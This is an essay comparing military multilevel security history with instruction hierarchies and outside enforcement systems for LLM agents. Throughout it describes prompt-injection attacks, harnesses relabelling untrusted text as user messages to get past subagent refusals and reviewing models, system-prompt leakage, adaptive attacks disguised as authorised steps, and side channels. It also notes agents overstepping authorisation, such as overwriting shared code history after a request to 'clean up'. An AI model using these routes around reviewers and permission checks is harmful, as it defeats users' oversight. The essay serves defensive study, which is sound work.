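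To stop this process from downgrading secrets unnoticed, SIGMA relied on users to check each write-down and press a special key to confirm it. In interviews at the end of the trial, few users understood what the keys were for, and many thought them an unnecessary bother. Wilson and colleagues suggest several reasons: the users with the most security training had moved to other posts, everyone worked in a Top Secret area and so thought less about levels, and the users trusted computers completely to keep secrets apart.

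Wilson and colleagues still judged the restrictions "tolerable". Lipner (2015) is much harsher in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, writing that the experiment showed a system based on Bell-LaPadula to be "almost unusable" for email at several levels. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the officers in Hawaii worked under relaxed rules, and the 1982 report also describes the interface of early designs based on the model as unacceptable. Lipner writes that the systems were unusable without exceptions, but that the exceptions undermined the model.

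### Local rules and a CD in a safe

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had similar trouble on Dockmaster, the Multics system its evaluators used when checking other organisations' products against the Orange Book. Dockmaster kept each vendor's confidential material in a separate category. The staff created a category called "extend_high" that included all the others, so that managers could follow every evaluation in one session. A manager logged in at extend_high could read every vendor's discussions but write only at that level.

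Bell-LaPadula allows reading down, so the new category did not break the model's basic rules. But it let some people see everything the categories were meant to keep apart, and Neumann calls it a terrible compromise. NSA evaluated other organizations' multilevel systems, but it found the standard rules too awkward for its own and changed them locally. Tom Van Vleck, who helped build the MLS features of Multics, writes in the same report that these changes were probably "illegal".

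Britain's Royal Air Force spent £500 million between 1989 and 1999 on a system to manage stores at its 80 bases. The system was to have two levels: Restricted for things like jet fuel and boot polish, and Secret for special stores such as nuclear bombs. The builders began with two databases connected by a pump. Then the Cold War ended and the government relaxed its classification rules. Almost all the remaining Secret information turned out to be static, such as operating manuals for bombs in storage, so the RAF put it on a CD and locked it in a safe. Other requirements also kept changing, so multilevel security explains only part of the cost.

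Microsoft avoided much of the trouble in Windows by leaving out Biba's ban on reading down. But a user working at a low integrity level still needed a higher one to change a system setting or install a component. Lipner, who worked at Microsoft, recalls in Neumann's report that the company adjusted the balance between strictness and convenience over several releases, starting with Vista.

The classification system behind the computers had similar problems. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded that it was no longer fit for purpose. The people who produced information weighed risks and benefits very differently from the people who needed it, and classification often depended more on the channel that carried the information than on the actual risk. In Iraq, images from Predator drones were Unclassified, and for a time the drones sent them without encryption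 because the Army feared that encryption would bring in NSA's bureaucracy and get in the way of the fighting.

### How labels creep

If labels never change, a process that starts at a low level can't open anything above it. Some systems avoided these refusals by letting labels rise during use. Under the high water mark principle, a process with the label (l₁, C₁) that reads a file with the label (l₂, C₂) gets the new label

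(max(l₁, l₂), C₁ ∪ C₂).

The process takes the higher of the two levels and all the codewords from both labels. Every file it creates afterwards gets the same label. Suppose an analyst is cleared for everything she opens:

1. Her process starts at Unclassified and reads a Secret Crypto file. The process becomes Secret Crypto, and so do the temporary files it creates.
2. It reads a Secret Nuclear file and becomes Secret Crypto Nuclear. It can no longer write to its earlier temporary files, because that would now be writing down.
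3. It opens an Unclassified spelling dictionary. Some versions of the principle also raise the label of any file a process opens, so the dictionary becomes Secret Crypto Nuclear, and colleagues who lack either codeword can't use it.

Neither operation in the formula can lower a label, so data and programs drift towards the most restrictive label they have touched, a problem known as label creep. If half the staff held each codeword, independently of the others, only about one person in a thousand could read a file that had collected ten codewords (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001).

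Label creep also enlarged the trusted computing base. A database or windowing system handles everybody's data, so it can collect so many labels that no single user has access to it. Builders therefore exempted such components from the flow rules, which made them part of the trusted computing base. As the base grew, evaluating it became more expensive and gave less assurance.

The low water mark principle works in the opposite direction, for integrity. A process at integrity level i₁ that reads data at level i₂ drops to min(i₁, i₂). The email agent would start the day at the employee's level and drop to the lowest level when it opened the stranger's message. It could no longer change her calendar, because that would be writing up. Any note it saved to memory would also be at the lowest level, so the next day's session would drop as soon as it read the note, even before opening any mail.

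A trained model doesn't have this problem, because it keeps acting for the employee after reading the stranger's message. This makes the agent more useful than a process under the low water mark, but removes the protection. Systems that track labels outside the model bring back some of the inconvenience.

### A compartment for everyone on the planet

Ordinary websites would have needed an enormous number of labels. In Neumann's report, Steven Bellovin imagines running a shop or a hospital's records system under MLS rules. An unknown visitor is Unclassified, and both ends of a network connection must have the same label, so the web server has to be Unclassified too. But the server needs to fetch the visitor's card number or test results, which other visitors must not see. Keeping visitors' data separate would take a compartment for each visitor, and Bellovin asks whether there should be one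 "for everyone on the planet".

Someone would also have to verify each visitor's compartment, so at least part of the web server would have to be trusted. To handle payments, someone would have to decide what level and compartment the billing computer should have. Bellovin also recalls a specialist at a medical centre telling him that its health records used about 160 permission bits. The actual number was twice that, because some patients had a "VIP bit" that gave their records extra protection.

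OpenAI's chain of command has no compartments, so a company whose agent serves a thousand customers still needs ordinary software to keep one customer's records out of another's conversation.

### One level per machine

Most government systems now run "system high", meaning the whole system operates at one level and everyone who uses it has the matching clearance. The United States has separate networks for Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. Many staff have a switch that connects one keyboard and screen to either of two computers, so they press a button where Paul Karger walked between huts. The multilevel systems still in use are mostly guards and one-way links between networks.

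Lipner's history suggests that the small market was the immediate cause. The Orange Book's developers expected vendors to have their existing products evaluated at C2, add mandatory access control to reach B1, which insiders called "training wheels", and then build systems for the higher grades. By 1990, Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems to have passed at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it, and IBM gave its B2 system to a consulting firm. Commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them.

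Evaluation also cost more than vendors had expected. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even for C2 products, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, multilevel systems rarely gave their most demanding customers the degree of security they wanted.

But the small market was partly a result of poor usability. In Neumann's report, Lipner says that usability and complexity were probably a major reason why too few customers wanted to buy. He also says that personal computers and network connections were getting cheaper, which gave the government an easy alternative to putting several levels on one machine. Few companies would have bought even a convenient system, because their security policies don't work like the government's rules for classified information. Usability thus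 seems to have mattered most inside government, where people wanted what MLS offered but disliked working with it.

The reasons involving cost and market size don't apply to instruction hierarchies. A company trains the ranking into its model, so every customer gets it without buying special hardware or rewriting applications. Any prediction from the history of multilevel systems therefore has to be based on inconvenience. Developers, users and vendors are likely to weaken rules they find inconvenient.

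### Untrusted text in privileged roles

Developers of multilevel systems exempted components that couldn't work under the rules. A developer building on a language model can similarly get around the privilege ranking by putting text in a higher role than its source should have, since the model is more likely to act on it there.

Coding agents do this routinely. A main agent often gives part of its work to a subagent. A well-trained subagent might not carry out an assignment delivered as tool output, so the harness presents it as a message from the user, although another model wrote it and may have taken the wording from a file or web page. He et al. found this kind of relabelling in all six coding harnesses they studied. It also happened when harnesses resumed a long-running goal or started a scheduled task. Text from outside could even become part of a subagent's system prompt.

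The change of role affected behaviour. In one comparison, a model refused a dangerous request that it recognised in tool output, but a subagent running the same model carried out the request when it arrived as a user message. A second model, which the harness used to review risky actions, correctly rated the action as high-risk but allowed it because the user appeared to have approved it. The subagent and the reviewer both applied the ranking correctly to the labels they received.

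Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same weakness in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Inside a subagent, the assignment looks like a request from the user, so Anthropic's reviewing model also checks the assignment when the main agent delegates it. He et al. still got their attacks past automatic review on all three harnesses that offered it.

Chat applications can have a simpler version of the problem. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* that instructions hidden in documents and pasted text could manipulate the output of popular platforms. One root cause was that the platforms joined uploaded material to the rest of the prompt without properly isolating it.

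Developers also use privileged roles to store secrets, although the system role gives a message authority without keeping it secret. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that over 80% of the applications it tested on each platform leaked the contents of their system prompts. About 52% of the developers of leaking applications had included defensive instructions, such as a ban on revealing the prompt. One popular travel planner had the key to a paid mapping service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

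These studies confirm that untrusted text ends up in privileged roles and that developers misjudge what the roles protect. They don't show how often a developer moves text into a more privileged role on purpose because the model kept ignoring it. That workaround would be the closest equivalent to exempting a program from the Bell-LaPadula rules.

### Approving by habit

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. A button for approving the email agent's messages to outside addresses would be a similar check. Like SIGMA's confirmation keys, these checks only work if the person looks at what she is confirming.

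According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users approve by habit. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

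Anthropic also reports a more direct test of attention. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour was being measured. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

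The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers became less careful as the session went on. If the employee caught dangerous requests at the same rate as testers who had seen 50 prompts, the stranger would get the invoices about 19 times out of 20.

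Reviewers of finished code show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed changes written by coding agents. Approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Some reviewers may have learned that the agent was reliable, but the study's analysis of the effort they put into comments favours habituation over a pure adjustment of trust. However, 35% of the reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably became stricter.

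Many users go further and turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules for allowing commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered the programs that run Python or JavaScript, which in practice permits almost anything. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully.

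*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that such choices "silently widen the trusted surface". The trusted computing base grew in much the same way, but here each user adds the exemptions, one click at a time, and nobody evaluates the result.

The approval prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In another 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

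Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked these requests depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The researchers recommend that tools not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. Otherwise, a system that learned from the employee's clicks could record sending invoices to strangers as her preference.

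### Fewer interruptions, more misses

Refusals and needless warnings drive customers away, so vendors have a reason to relax strict rules. OpenAI's IH-Challenge training slightly lowered user preference scores, which suggests that vendors do face this pressure.

The clearest published example of the trade-off is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a reviewing model replaces most permission prompts. In Anthropic's two-stage review, a fast filter errs towards blocking, then a slower check uses written reasoning to re-examine whatever the filter flagged.

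| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In the test of harmless actions, which used 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage reduced needless blocks from about 850 to about 40. But it also more than doubled the share of dangerous actions that the system missed, to 17%, a rough figure because the test included only 52 such actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise overwriting its shared history.

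Whether auto mode loosens oversight depends on what a user did before. Anthropic says it is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. Auto mode also sets aside users' broadest permission rules, removing some of the exemptions they had given themselves. In later tests, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in the experiment with paid testers.

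There is less evidence that vendors relax the trained ranking itself. In October 2025, OpenAI made the lowest level less strict by clarifying that relevant tool output may sometimes have implicit authority. But it kept the chain of command in its October 2026 revision, and its newer models resist injections better than its older ones. So far, vendors have made the clearest concessions to convenience in the checks that interrupt users, where people readily notice mistakes.

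### More levels than people can assign

Classification markings tended to multiply. The US government had more than 50 markings for sensitive but unclassified information before it adopted a single scheme, and agencies had invented some of them without coordinating. Replacing them took more than a decade.

The published instruction hierarchies have not grown in this way, and OpenAI's chain of command is still short. The growth is happening outside it, in project files, reusable skills, subagents and users' own permission rules, each of which needs some degree of authority. The low scores on ManyIH-Bench suggest that models have trouble applying long rankings, but the test supplied the correct ranks, so it doesn't show whether people could have assigned them.

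The nearest evidence comes from people writing permission rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked people without professional software backgrounds to set rules in plain language for what an agent could do. The 113 participants then supervised a simulated day of work in which the agent took actions beyond what they had requested. According to the summary by Salerno and colleagues, the participants' own rules blocked less of this overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time.

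Setting rules in advance therefore isn't an easy cure for approval fatigue. However, the participants were writing permissions for actions, not ranking sources of text, and professional developers might do better. The prediction that people will assign levels wrongly is plausible but has less support than the prediction about habitual approval.

### Failures that nobody notices

An instruction hierarchy requires almost no work from the user, which is part of its appeal. An officer using SIGMA had to choose a level when she logged in, classify every message and confirm each write-down, while the email agent's user just types a request. Permission prompts are added to the trained ranking, so the evidence of fatigue shows a problem with the prompts, not the ranking. If training alone could provide enough protection, people would have little to work around.

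The two kinds of system also differ in how easily people notice when a rule blocks something legitimate. A multilevel system that blocks a legitimate reply annoys the sender immediately. Prospective users of SIGMA objected to the strict rule during the design stage, when its designers could still change it. A trained model sometimes refuses openly, but it can also mistake a client's reasonable request for an injection and leave it out of the morning summary. The employee who reads the summary doesn't know that anything is missing, so she doesn't complain.

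Users are therefore less likely to resist a trained ranking than they were to resist Bell-LaPadula, but they are less able to report its mistakes. Vendors have to find those mistakes through tests and monitoring. Otherwise, they will mostly hear complaints about visible refusals and will face more pressure to relax the ranking than to fix it.

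## Enforcing privilege outside the model

By the standards of multilevel systems, an agent's model is an untrusted program. It may propose any action, but ordinary code should decide which actions to allow based on the data that influenced them.

The simplest version is the mail tool with an approval button for outside addresses, which fails if the employee clicks it out of habit. Since 2025, researchers have developed designs that use information beyond the address to allow more actions without the employee's approval.

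### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two models. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.

Suppose the employee asks the agent to summarise the stranger's message and send the summary to Priya. CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows:

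1. The privileged model sees her request but not the message. It writes a program that fetches the message, gets a summary, looks up Priya's address and sends the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the message and records that it came from an outside sender.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the interpreter marks as derived from the stranger's text.
4. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy to the email. The address came from the firm's directory and belongs to a colleague, so the policy can allow the email to contain text derived from the message.

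The stranger can't get invoices by asking for them, even if the quarantined model treats his request as genuine, because no step in the program opens an invoice. He also can't redirect the summary by saying that Daniel has taken over from Priya, since the privileged model set the recipient before the quarantined model read the message, but he can still affect what the summary says.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the policies as Python functions that inspect a tool call and its arguments, then allow or deny it and give a reason. They matter most when an argument has to come from untrusted text. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such a case with a smart lock in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. The homeowner asked CaMeL to give a daughter access, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL's plan was correct, but an attacker had added text to the message that substituted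 his own ID, so he got access to the house. A policy could require IDs to come from a trusted source, but it would also block the genuine request, because the daughter's real ID arrives in the same message.

### FIDES: labels that combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One is for secrecy and can be a set R of people allowed to read the data. The other, i, is for integrity and records whether the data is trusted. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

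(R₁, i₁) ⊔ (R₂, i₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, trusted only if i₁ and i₂ are both trusted).

Suppose only the employee and Priya may read the list of priority clients, and only the employee and the stranger may read the stranger's message. Anything the agent writes using both may go only to the employee. This is the old high water mark calculation in a different form, because each new restriction removes readers, as each new codeword did.

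In FIDES, a model called the planner chooses each next step. Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares the label of everything the planner has read with the tool's policy. Once the planner has read a stranger's message, the code blocks any mail tool that requires trusted data. To avoid this, FIDES puts untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then pass the variable to a tool without reading the text.

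If the planner needs to know something about the message's contents, a quarantined model reads them and answers in a fixed format. For example, it might answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the message is routine. The stranger can then influence the planner by at most one bit per question. Somebody still has to decide that the planner may treat this bit as trusted, which is a small endorsement of the stranger's text.

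With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, attacks got through every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding the text alone was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

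Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. A model writes the rules from the user's request and can revise them as the work goes on, but ordinary code enforces them. For the summary, the rules might allow the agent to read one message and send one email to Priya, which would stop it from sending the invoices.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent doesn't track where the data in the arguments came from. If the employee asks the agent to answer routine messages, the rules have to allow some email to outside addresses. Progent then can't detect whether an address came from the employee or the stranger. But developers can add Progent to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires them to rewrite the agent.

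### Mandatory access control for agents

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues proposed SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework whose labels draw on Bell-LaPadula and Biba. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what kind of action it takes, how sensitive the action is, and the integrity and privacy of what it returns. SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between users, agents and tools, and checks it before each tool call. One rule denies any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

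If the email agent's developer labelled the mail tools in that way, the rule would block every routine reply as well as the invoices. A rule can instead prompt the user, but the user can then create a permanent exception by choosing "Always allow this pattern", so the framework is less mandatory than its name suggests.

Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in their tests and that SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But they measured protection on one pair of benchmarks and usefulness on another, so the results don't show both at once.

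*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a finer-grained system, CXI. Each important field of an action, such as the recipient of an email, needs its own authority, and so does the decision to act. Trusted code can extract a narrow value from an outside message and release it for one field only. Tomas's message could therefore supply the delivery day for a reply without supplying an address for the invoices.

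CXI also tracks why the agent chose a value. Daniel's address comes from the firm's own directory, but if the stranger's message led the agent to pick it, CXI treats the recipient as untrusted. In 400 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised actions, and the agent safely completed 231 (58%).

### What the tests found

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, when both used OpenAI's o3 model. No injection within its developers' threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Progent's developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

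Narisetty and colleagues, who collected these figures, objected that most of them came from fixed attacks, which had also made many trained defences look strong. They tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three of AgentDojo's sets of tasks, running each three times. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. They also hand-wrote an adaptive attack that disguised the malicious action as a necessary step the user had already authorised. This attack was meant to fool the model that revises Progent's rules, but it succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

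The milder wording may have made the attack less persuasive to the agent. The averages also include one set of tasks in which no attack succeeded even without Progent. Excluding that set, the average attack success rate is about 39% without Progent, 6% with it and 4% for the adaptive attack. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

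AutoDojo provides a stronger test. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write new injections over six rounds, giving it the success counts of earlier attempts as feedback. The table gives their results on AgentDojo.

| Model | Attack success: undefended | Progent | CaMeL | Tasks completed without attacks: undefended | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
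| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

Both defences held up well, whereas PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let through 28.0% of the new ones. But the attacker didn't know which defence it faced, and Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers had far more resources, never tested a design of this kind. CaMeL also reduced usefulness by far more than the seven points its developers reported, perhaps partly because these models are worse than o3 at writing a complete program in advance.

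Progent did much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks without Progent but only 6.7% with it, and 12.7% of the new attacks still succeeded. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing extensive policies for each set of tasks. AgentDyn's developers had tried CaMeL and found that it completed none of the tasks.

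ROPE, a newer system, blocks a sensitive argument if its value comes from untrusted content. With the same model, it completed 43.3% of the AgentDyn tasks and let through 2.9% of attacks. ROPE and AutoDojo share some developers, so an outside test would be useful.

*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) reported a similar trade-off. On newly generated attack cases, CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to screen what the agent reads, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. Many firms would prefer PromptArmor on those figures, although screening models have done badly against persistent attackers.

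### Coding agents and the shell

These designs work best when an agent has a modest number of well-defined tools. Many coding agents instead have a shell, a single tool that can run almost any command. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted Progent's rules and CaMeL's central idea to such agents and tested them with five models. Neither measurably reduced attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success rose from 6.5% to 27.1% under the Progent-style rules.

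Nguyen and colleagues stress that these results apply to their adaptations of the two systems, not to every version. Even so, a shell is hard to control with rules about actions, because one permitted command can start a script that does many other things.

Meta-SecAlign, a trained defence, did cut the attack success rate, from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These attacks were fixed, and the same defence had done badly against the adaptive attacks used by Nasr and colleagues. Even so, the comparison shows that enforcement outside the model can fail where training helps.

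### Who assigns the first label

Moving the decision out of the model makes the trusted computing base much smaller, but whoever assigns the first labels still belongs to it. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, the developer writes a few lines for each tool that say whether its results are trusted and how confidential they are. Ideally, the tools' developers would assign SEAgent's labels too. Ji and colleagues lacked the necessary details about the tools, so they had a language model propose labels and people check them.

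Labelling by tool is too crude for a mailbox, which holds messages from both colleagues and strangers. FIDES can label each message separately, but the sender may not be the author, as when a colleague forwards something from outside. Internal databases have the same problem. In one attack in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the injection starts as text in a SQL database and then passes from one agent to another. A developer who labelled everything in the firm's database as trusted would have labelled the injection as trusted too.

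### What happens when a label is missing

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its agent-building software. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warned that if a developer forgot to label a tool, the system would treat it as trusted and public. The cautious defaults would be untrusted and private.

Microsoft's product documentation gives a different default. It treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted and a separate unlabelled item of content as trusted, but both as public. The newer default for tool output protects integrity, because output from a tool the developer forgot to label can't influence a sensitive action, but it doesn't protect secrecy. If the email agent's developer forgot to label the tool that fetches the priority list, FIDES would let the agent send the list to anyone.

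SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, whereas CXI rejects any field that its policy doesn't classify. CXI's approach is closer to the Orange Book's treatment of unlabelled tapes, but every field a developer forgets to classify stops some legitimate work. Developers under pressure to get an agent running will be tempted to choose SEAgent's default.

Correct labels also bring back label creep. Microsoft warns that once an untrusted item enters the conversation, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer removes the item. SEAgent avoids some of this by clearing its graph after each request and restoring only the earlier material that a model selects as needed for the next request.

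### Side channels in CaMeL

CaMeL's developers found ways to leak information from their own system. Narisetty and colleagues list two that worked, one through indirect dependencies and the other through errors an attacker triggers. The developers also discussed a timing channel, which their implementation reduces, and concluded that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

The first kind could arise in the email agent if a program opened a supplier's web page once for each client on the priority list. The requests would contain no names, but the supplier could count them to learn how many clients are on the list. In the second kind, a message might make a step fail for only some values of a secret. If the program stops at the error, an outsider expecting a later email learns something about the secret when that email doesn't arrive.

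Both are implicit flows. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic label tracking in general has the same limit, because it enforces explicit secrecy, which covers only direct copying. They consider this enough to stop most practical injections. A patient attacker may still be able to extract a short secret through implicit flows.

### Tasks that depend on what the message says

Costa and colleagues give a definition that helps to explain where the lost tasks go. Let D be the possible contents of the mailbox and other data, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the contents are d. The task is data independent if

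⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of tool calls, with one final response, completes it whatever the data contains. If tools can pass text to each other without the planner seeing it, sending Priya a summary is data-independent, because the calls are the same for every message. Doing everything on Tomas's list is not, because a list about invoices requires different calls from a list about floor plans. A planner that never learns anything about the text can complete only data-independent tasks.

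A planner can undo its own protection by trying to help with a task whose steps depend on data it has not seen. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes how CaMeL handled a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had not seen the file, so it wrote a loop that called whichever tool each instruction needed. With CaMeL's policies turned off, an attacker who controlled the file could therefore control the tools. In another category of tests, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded without the policies. Turning the policies on stopped every attack but sharply reduced the number of tasks completed.

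AutoDojo has tasks much like Tomas's list, in which the user lets outside text decide what the agent should do. On these tasks, with GPT-4o-mini, three filters let through 46% to 54% of the new attacks, while Progent let through 8.3%. Progent does better partly because, on many of these tasks, its rules allow the agent to read but not to change anything, which is safe but leaves the user's task undone.

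Newer designs may reduce this drawback. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a system in which the agent can look at some data and then write a further program. A type checker examines each program before it runs and rejects any that breaks the developer's policy. In the email agent, the developer could define a type of address that only the firm's directory can create, so that no program could send mail to an address copied from a message. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. The type would guarantee where an address came from, but a stranger's remark about Daniel could still influence which colleague the agent picks.

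### Harm without a forbidden action

Rules about tool calls don't protect the employee from misleading text. If the stranger's message leads the quarantined model to write a false summary, CaMeL will deliver it to her. Its developers say they didn't set out to prevent this. Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more text that agents write.

A document can also cause harm when the user has asked the agent to act on its contents. One AutoDojo task is to pay a bill stored in a file. In the successful attack, the file contained a plausible bill with a notice that the payment account had changed, and none of its sentences read as an instruction. Checking where the account details came from doesn't help much, because the correct ones would also have come from the file.

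CaMeL's threat model excludes payments directed by a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems had much the same few failures remaining, and suggests that these mark "the semantic limit of information-flow defences". Preventing them requires some knowledge of what the document should say, such as a record of a supplier's usual account.

### What training is still for

Most of an email agent's work involves deciding how to carry out permitted actions. The developer may want replies in English when a client asks for French. The employee may want two lines about each message when one message contains an instruction to quote it in full. A rule about tool calls would allow any of these outcomes, but a model trained to rank instructions by privilege can pick the right one.

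Training also affects how the agent reports untrusted claims. When it summarizes the stranger's message, it should tell the employee that he wants three invoices and says she has agreed, rather than that she needs to send three invoices. Both summaries would go to the same person and carry the same labels, but the second might still lead her to send him the invoices.

The outside systems also rely on models. Progent needs one to write its rules, and CaMeL and FIDES use one to read untrusted text. Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal, which puts a fixed check on every tool call that writes or shares data. Against their attack that presents a request for secrets as shared work, FlowSeal reduced the share of items leaked from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence.

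FlowSeal's fixed code determines when a check is necessary and where data may go, but it cannot detect whether a draft reveals a protected record in different words. FlowSeal uses a model for that check and gives it only the records and the proposed text, so the outsider's conversation never reaches it. It is sensible to let code handle whatever follows from origin and destination, and to use a model only to judge meaning, in as narrow a setting as possible.

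### Two layers

The case for combining training with outside enforcement is that an attack on a protected action has to get past both. In rough terms,

P(harm) = P(M) × P(R | M),

where M means that the model attempts the attacker's action and R means that the rules allow it. In the AutoDojo results, Progent let through between a tenth and a little over a quarter of the attacks that worked without it, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini with Progent still failed 7.7% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted most attacks by itself, failed 0.5% of the time. The attacks were different in each case, so these ratios are only approximate, but better training and outside rules both seem to have helped.

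Training alone lets many attacks through. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, and 66% at the maximum budget. A model that resists most injections would also trigger fewer refusals and approval requests from the outside layer, so the employee might pay more attention to those she saw.

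The main objection is that a trained defence may make people careless about enforcing privilege outside the model. A firm that sees its agent ignore every injection for six months may decide that it no longer needs the approval button, or may give the agent access to the payment system. A rare failure would then do more damage. FlowSeal shows how easily designers can come to depend on training. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, although they accept that it could make an agent disclose secrets without triggering their defence. To justify this, they cite OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that Gray Swan still found vulnerable to repeated attempts.

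The studies here do not measure whether better-trained models lead firms to weaken their outside rules, so the objection rests on plausibility and on how users already treat permission prompts. Outside enforcement can also create false confidence, because a developer who installed rules like those in the INFUSE tests might wrongly believe that the coding agent was protected.

One precaution is to set permissions as if the model had no training against injections. Microsoft's rule of thumb is, in effect, that a model's mistake or an injection can cause anything the agent can do in response to a user's prompt. By that standard, the email agent should have no tool that can send invoices to a new address without a check, however well its model scores.

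Enforcement outside the model can also help a firm judge the model's training. FIDES logs the calls it blocks, and developers can run it in a mode that records violations without stopping them. Some entries will be legitimate work that FIDES flagged because of its labels. Others will be actions that nobody at the firm asked for, and each of those is a failure of the model's training against a real message.
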